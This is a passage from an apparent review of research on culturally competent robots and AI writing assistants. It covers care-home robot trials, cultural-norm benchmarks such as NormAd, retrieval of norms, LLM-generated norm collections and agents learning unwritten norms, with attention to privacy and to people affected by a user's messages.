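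*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system stores a probability for each habit in each culture, such as a 0.7 chance that a British person does some sport. If Dorothy Smith says she does none, the robot records a probability of 0 for her and uses that from then on. Her answers also change its other guesses. If someone reports several Italian habits, the robot raises the probability that they have others, whatever nationality it started with.

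Bruno and colleagues tested the method using 124 Italians' and 35 Germans' answers to 122 questions about food, sport, holidays and manners. They simulated asking the questions in different orders and counted how many it took to find each person's "yes" answers. The best method needed less than half as many questions as a random order to find half of the "yes" answers. It still beat a random order when it started by assuming the person was probably Japanese. In over 85% of the tests, it eventually settled on the nationality the person had declared.

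A random order is easy to beat, and asking about the most common habits in all three countries would be a better comparison. The advantage was large for holidays, which differ by country, and much smaller for sport.

One result supports treating even a person's own answers as uncertain evidence. Some versions skipped related questions after a "no", so someone who said they didn't eat breakfast wasn't asked about coffee at breakfast. These versions missed at least one "yes" for 65% of the Italians and 74% of the Germans, because people answer inconsistently. A version that treated "yes" as a probability of 0.8 and "no" as 0.2 found every "yes" and needed about as few questions.

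### The trial in care homes

Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested the system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. They randomly assigned residents to one of three groups:

- A robot with cultural defaults, which greeted an English resident with a wave and suggested topics such as football.
- A robot with generic defaults, which might greet the same person with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling.
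- Usual care without a robot.

Each robot was a Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall, and residents could use it in six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. In the second week, both versions adapted to the resident's answers, but only the version with cultural defaults used an answer on one subject to revise its guesses about other subjects. The residents didn't know which version they had.

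Thirty-three people completed the trial, of whom 15 identified with English culture, 15 with Indian and 3 with Japanese. In the table, emotional wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100 and perceived cultural competence from 0 to 28.

| Group | People | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Competence after one week | Competence after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural defaults | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
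| Robot with generic defaults | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | – | – |

Emotional wellbeing improved significantly more with the culturally informed robot than with usual care (p = 0.019). The trial found no significant effects on loneliness or physical health.

Most of the difference in wellbeing comes from the 15-point fall in the usual-care group, not the 6-point rise in the robot group. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some residents may have been disappointed not to get a robot. Wellbeing was the only one of twelve outcomes to differ significantly between these two groups. If the outcomes were independent and the robot had no effect, there would be a 46% chance of at least one reaching significance.

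The comparison between the two robots is more informative about cultural defaults. Residents rated the culturally informed robot slightly higher for cultural competence, but the final gap of about one point is smaller than its standard error. Both ratings rose by nearly two points in the second week, which could reflect the personal adaptation or practice with the robot. The paper's discussion reports a nearly significant difference between the robots in overall mental health (p = 0.065), but one of its tables gives the same p-value for the comparison with usual care.

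In *The CARESSES study protocol*, Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) planned for 45 residents and acknowledged that they couldn't calculate how many they would need. With groups of 12 and 11, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The trial found no clear difference, but it was too small to show whether cultural defaults help. It does show that such a system can run in care homes and that most people who start will finish, since only two of the 35 residents withdrew. Because both robots adapted to the person, the trial also can't show how either would compare with a robot that followed a hard rule.

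### Effort, privacy and other people

Learning from a person takes some of their time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. For one group, the model used a personal questionnaire that took a median of 26 minutes, for another it remembered earlier conversations, and for a third it had no personal information. Participants noticed the personalisation but didn't find the replies any more appropriate.

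After the first day, people with a personalised model were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But the model with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. Although the study concerned advice rather than tone, it gives developers reason to check whether a long questionnaire helps before asking people to complete it.

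Personal learning also requires personal data. In the same study, the number of personal details people shared grew faster with the model that remembered earlier conversations, but people's ratings of how much they had disclosed didn't differ. Users may not notice how much they are giving away. Other people's privacy is also at risk. Bruno and colleagues warned in 2018 that a care robot may store the names and health information of a resident's relatives, and a writing assistant could similarly build up a file on the manager in Dhaka, who never agreed to it.

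For each preference, the weighted estimate uses only two numbers about a person, the average of the observations and how many there are, so the assistant could keep those and delete the messages behind them. It may not need demographic details either, because they reduced the typical model's prediction error by only 1% to 3% in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

The hardest problem arises when a message affects someone other than the user. The user's wishes can largely settle how the assistant speaks to the user. But if the user in Dhaka likes blunt messages, forty blunt messages show what the user is willing to write, not how a trainee feels on receiving one. An assistant that learned only from the user's edits could become steadily harsher towards the trainee while still estimating the user's preference accurately.

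The assistant could warn the user that a sentence may humiliate the trainee, then let the user decide, since the user may know that the two of them always joke this way. A warning isn't enough if the user wants to forward the trainee's medical note to the whole office, because the user can't waive the trainee's privacy. PragAlign's questions about audience and permission can reveal such a conflict, but the user's answer may not resolve it. The trainee and the rest of the office also have a say in what their shared norms allow.

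## Taking norms from communities

An assistant can learn one person's preferences from their edits, but everyone who works in an office shares its norms. People in the Dhaka office might expect one another to copy in a supervisor whenever a deadline moves. A norm module could find such norms in a written collection, ask the people concerned, or watch how the group behaves. Each source gives a norm a different grounding, meaning the evidence and authority behind it.

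### From a country to a rule of thumb

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NORMAD*, tested how much a specific norm helps a language model. Their benchmark, NormAd, has 2,633 short scenes about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that draws on interviews with community members and reviews by experts. In one scene, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home. The model has to decide whether this is acceptable, and can answer yes, no or neutral. It receives one of three kinds of information:

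- A country, such as India.
- The country and a value, such as "respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene".
- A rule of thumb, such as "Avoid eating food with your left hand".

The table shows the three most accurate models when the prompt named a country and a value. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Information | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
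| Country | 56% | 55% | 51% | Not tested |
| Country and value | 59% | 63% | 62% | 91.6% |
| Rule of thumb | 82% | 69% | 88% | 95.6% |

Compared with giving models only the country, adding a value raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, and giving the rule of thumb raised it by 14 to 37 points. GPT-4's result may be too high because Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write the scenes.

The values in NormAd are also more helpful than a score on Hofstede's dimensions would be. GPT-4 wrote each value to fit a particular rule, so "cleanliness and hygiene" at least suggests a rule about hands and food.

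Two Indian graduate students judged 480 scenes from around the world using the rules of thumb, and their results show that the task is easy for people once they know the rule. Using the country and value instead, three students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 scenes about their own country, and the majority was right on 33 of the 36 scenes. The models had to cover 75 countries, so the gap of almost 30 points between people and models probably exaggerates the models' disadvantage.

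These models are old, but naming the country didn't help a newer one. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on NormAd when the prompt left out the country and 54% when the prompt included it.

### When the stated norm is wrong or irrelevant

Specific norms have an advantage only if they are correct. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 9,261 scenes based on the Cultural Atlas. They asked three models to give advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

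| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cultural information | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

All three models did worse with a false norm, such as a statement that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly, than with no cultural information. The models still retained their information about the country. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama's access to the false norm while it was answering, its share of matching advice rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as without a stated norm.

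A high score with true norms mostly shows that the model follows what it reads, because the correct answer comes from the same norm that the model receives. Training on examples with false norms raised the share of matching advice under a false norm to between 85% and 93%, with slightly worse results when the norm was true. A model trained this way relies more on its own knowledge, which helps only where that knowledge is sound.

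A true norm can also do harm if it is irrelevant to the situation. In NormAd, the right answer is "neutral" when a scene neither follows nor breaks the rule. People given the rule recognised 98% of these scenes, but the best models recognised only 42%.

*Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* (2026) tested 12 models across three countries and five language conditions, changing one part of a NormAd prompt at a time. Models were 17.8 points more accurate when given explicit norms than when given only a country name. Rules that didn't apply to the scene reduced accuracy by 24.5 points.

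If both figures have the same starting point, a module that adds one norm to every prompt has to pick a relevant one at least 58% of the time to help. At 70%, the average gain is only about 5 points.

Changing the language of the prompt reversed 9% to 14% of the judgements, but average accuracy doesn't show this because about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Among 1,000 judgements, for example, 60 could become right and another 60 wrong without changing the score. A user in Dhaka who switched from English to Bengali might get the opposite advice about the same dinner.

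### Looking up a norm

*MINDS* (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025) presents Norm-RAG, a system whose main task is choosing a relevant norm. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds text related to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. Norm-RAG follows a conversation and decides which kind of norm the latest remark involves, such as one about requests or apologies, and whether the speaker has kept to it.

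The system first divides a document about norms into passages, starting a new one where the topic changes. A language model then describes each passage, and the conversation, in four ways: what the speaker wants to achieve, how the speakers relate to each other, how they phrase things, and what in the situation makes the norm apply. The system compares the two descriptions on each point and averages the results:

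similarity = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4

Suppose the user in Dhaka asks the manager for three more days, and the collection contains two norms about asking for things. The numbers are invented.

| Norm | Aim | Relationship | Wording | Situation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a superior | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Favours between friends | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

The average treats the two norms as equally relevant, although the second applies to a different relationship. Brown and Levinson's sum has the same weakness. As a safeguard, Norm-RAG then has a language model reorder the best candidates and explain its first choice.

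Sahu and colleagues tested the system on 31 conversations in which one person spoke English and the other spoke Mandarin or Spanish. It identified the kind of norm correctly 64.4% of the time with Llama 3.1, compared with 56.4% for the same model on its own. The best version, which used GPT-4o, reached 70.4%. With Phi-4, the full system was slightly worse than a simpler prompt at judging whether the speaker had followed the norm. Retrieval therefore helps a little, and it helps some models more than others.

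A module also needs to specify whether a norm applies to the assistant. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. A custom of addressing elders formally matters when a user in Dhaka writes to an older client, but it may not govern how the assistant addresses an older user.

Cheng and colleagues built a test that a norm module could adapt. One language model selects norms relevant to a user's question from the NormAd collection, and another checks whether an assistant's reply breaks them. Violation rates ranged from 4% to 23%, depending on the assistant and the type of norm. Naming the country reduced Gemini 2 Flash's violations of norms between people from 22% to 16%, but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 4% to 7%. The exact rates are uncertain because experts haven't yet validated the judgements of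 the selecting and checking models.

### Collections written by a language model

Writing a norm collection by hand is slow. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) describe *NormBank*, a collection of 155,000 norms, each attached to details such as the setting, the people's roles and the country. They note that even a slight change in these details can cancel a norm.

In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write norms. They gave it 28,804 combinations of social factors, such as a formal request from a student to a professor, and collected 155,929 norms for American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan culture. They also used ChatGPT to decide which of these norms were correct. If ChatGPT wrote a norm based on a stereotype, it probably also accepted that norm when checking it. A module that retrieves the norm would then give the stereotype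 back to a language model as if it were outside evidence.

People from each culture rated a sample of 200 norms for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. The British norms averaged 3.16, and those for the other five cultures averaged between 3.84 and 4.05. Different people rated each culture, so the British raters may simply have been stricter. Pham and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often ignored some of the social factors and wrote norms that were too general.

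The collection was still useful in one test. Llama 3 by itself scored 72.5 on a set of statements about regional etiquette. It scored 75.3 with norms retrieved from the ChatGPT collection and 68.9 with norms from NormBank. The two collections have different formats, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT's norms are more accurate than people's. Both worked best when the prompt contained only one retrieved norm, which fits the evidence that irrelevant norms hurt performance.

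Better models may not solve the problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size.

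The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scene, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. None of them reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the prompts were in Arabic.

Norms written by such a model could therefore be too similar across countries as well as too stereotyped. The survey would be a better source, since participants answered direct questions about an action in a situation. But most participants were students, and the survey's results are still averages for whole societies.

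### Asking the people affected

Developers can also work out norms with the people a system will affect. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a way to do this and to check the results for contradictions. They call it the SLEEC process, after the five kinds of norm in the title, and divide it into five stages:

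1. List what the system can perceive and do.
2. Agree on rules with users, lawyers, ethicists, regulators and others.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Build the rules into the system.
5. Verify that the finished design obeys them.

Their example is a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot can detect a fall and call for help, but the people consulted also wanted it to respect the user's autonomy. They agreed on this rule:

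*When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case don't call for four minutes.*

Software for checking rules found two problems. The first is a conflict with another rule, which requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. The second problem is that the robot would never call for an unconscious person, who needs help most but can't agree to the call.

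Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute and apply it only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for an answer. The shorter ban removes the conflict, but it also weakens the user's refusal, because the rule no longer forbids a call after one minute. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the longer ban. The software can detect that two rules conflict, but people have to decide how long a refusal should count.

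The last stage can reveal design mistakes. In one version, the robot finished fetching ingredients before responding to a fall, and the verification tool produced a sequence of events in which the robot called for help too late.

This is a hard rule, but it avoids the main fault of a country table. It applies when someone falls, which the robot can observe, and its exception depends on what that person wants. A writing assistant could follow a similar rule for other people's private information, such as not sending a draft that contains someone's health details unless that person has agreed. "Be tactful with the trainee" would be much harder to write as such a rule, because no single event shows that a sentence is tactless.

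The process is also expensive, because developers have to repeat it for each application. If the people consulted can't agree, the project may have to stop, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome when the alternative is a system that violates norms. Engineers can change a rule later without retraining the whole system. But Calinescu and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to let a system adapt to a user's customs after release while keeping the guarantees from the earlier checks. They report no trial in which users compared the resulting robot with one built another way.

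### Learning from repeated encounters

A group's unwritten norms are hard to collect in advance. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* tested whether models can learn them from experience. It uses 1,264 invented scenes set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a small language model, the learner, tries to get something from a character played by a larger model. The character knows the local norm but doesn't explain it, and grants the request only if the learner has respected the norm. Afterwards, the larger model gives the learner a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1.

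The study compared two kinds of memory. The first is a set of notes about the other character, updated at every turn. The second is a set of general norms, written after the conversation ends in light of the reputation score. Each learner went through the same scenes three times.

| Learner | Average reputation, no memory | Updates every turn | Updates after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
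| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Waiting until the end worked best for all six models in the study. A single turn may be too little evidence for a norm, because a character might frown for many reasons. The result also supports waiting until an exchange with the manager is over before changing a writing assistant's rules.

Part of the learners' improvement came from repeated scenes, since their memory always retrieved notes about the current scene. On new scenes, the norms they wrote down raised Gemma4-E4B's reputation by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. These gains are smaller but more relevant to a norm module, which rarely handles exactly the same situation twice.

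Another test used 15 scenes with norms that people had deliberately changed, such as showing special respect to children instead of seniors. Memory improved Gemma4-E4B's reputation from −0.42 to −0.03, so the model had learned something it couldn't have known from its training, but it still failed about as often as it succeeded.

The feedback was also much clearer than it would be in an office. A manager doesn't give every email a score, and may grant an extension despite an irritating message. The learners gained experience, but no community taught them. The norms came from existing collections, including the Cultural Atlas, and a language model acted them out. People from the five countries found stereotypes in 10% of the scenes they checked, mostly in the roles of Japanese women.

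### Forty-eight invented norms

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues removed both the score and any help from earlier cultural knowledge. They invented 48 norms that no model could have learned in training, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore" or including a lightning bolt in every message. A newcomer joined two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning if the newcomer's message followed the hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response."

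Remembering past discussions wasn't enough to learn the norms, even for a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added four designs of norm module:

- Direct Edit rewrites the newcomer's message to resemble the other agents' messages.
- Infer and Edit first writes down the supposed norm, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares accepted messages with rejected ones.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe and expect.

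Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best on average, with a success rate of 61%. The choice of language model mattered even more. Averaged over the four designs, Gemma 4 31B followed the norms 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard.

Small changes in a norm could have large effects. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B opened its messages with the invented word the norm required 62% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 2% of the time when it was "zorbax". A developer who had tested only "gramblix" might have concluded that the module could learn any opening word.

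In the harder test, individual agents had habits that the group didn't enforce. One agent might write everything in lower case, while the norm required only a smiley face. The modules copied these habits along with the norm. Modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt as the norm but also treated a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as required in every message.

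Copying everything can be sensible when it has no downside and the newcomer doesn't know which behaviour matters. Young children also copy unnecessary actions, but do so less when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the modules would also copy less by limiting messages to 200 words and giving some agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The modules had information about the limit but kept copying. The performance of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, fell by more than half, both in following the norm and in answering the questions.

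The modules often had access to the evidence they needed. If two agents accept each other's messages and only one writes sonnets, the group can't require sonnets. A module could use this reasoning to propose a norm, then leave out one feature at a time to see whether the other agents still reply. That experiment is harmless among software agents, but a user in Dhaka wouldn't want an assistant to learn by trial and error which omissions offend their manager.

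This test is strict because its norms are invented, whereas an assistant in a real office could also draw on general knowledge from its training. A model trained on many emails would probably predict that a greeting matters more than a colleague's fondness for exclamation marks. But general knowledge helps least with local customs, which are what an assistant most needs to learn from the group.

### Who decides, and who can object

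The three sources differ in who has authority over a norm and how a mistake comes to light.

| Source | Who has authority | How the norm changes | Whether someone can trace it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collection | Its editors, or the model that wrote it | Someone revises the entry | Yes, if entries name their sources | The norm is irrelevant, outdated or a stereotype |
| The people affected | Those whom the developers consult | People revise the rule and engineers check it again | Yes, back to the principle behind it | The rule leaves out a person or situation |
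| Experience | Whoever rewards or ignores a message | The system updates it after new encounters | Only to past messages, which may not explain it | The system copies a habit |

Using a collection of norms takes the least effort of the three, and a user who sees the norm can dispute it. But the user in Dhaka has no say in what an Australian website or a language model contributes about Bangladesh. Consulting people gives them a say, and is worth the effort when a mistake could injure someone or reveal a secret, but it would take far too long for the wording of routine emails.

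Learning norms from experience is the best way to keep up with change, but it gives the most authority to people who can reward or punish others. If a manager answers flattering messages and ignores complaints about unpaid Saturday work, an assistant could learn that complaining breaks an office norm, one that the staff who object had no part in making. The assistant can't tell from a missing reply whether a message was rude, inconvenient or lost among fifty others.

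Developers can combine observing a community's norms with asking about them. An assistant might notice that messages to clients in an office nearly always use the respectful *apni*, then ask the user whether this is a rule before applying it. The user's answer adds the authority that observation lacks, and asking also lets the user discard a copied habit.

### The ecological fallacy in a small group

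Norms taken from a community are still claims about a group, so they carry a risk of the ecological fallacy even when the group is smaller. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant account of each country and leaves out differences between regions and social classes. A norm for "the Dhaka office" could likewise describe senior staff but not trainees.

A team average can be a better guide than a country average to how directly someone likes to be addressed. But even if differences between teams accounted for 20% of the variance in that preference, the other 80% would be among members of the same team.

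A local norm is a better guide to how the group will react than to what a member wants. If an office's custom is to use *apni* with clients, the assistant still has no reason to address the user formally or to assume that the user agrees with the custom.
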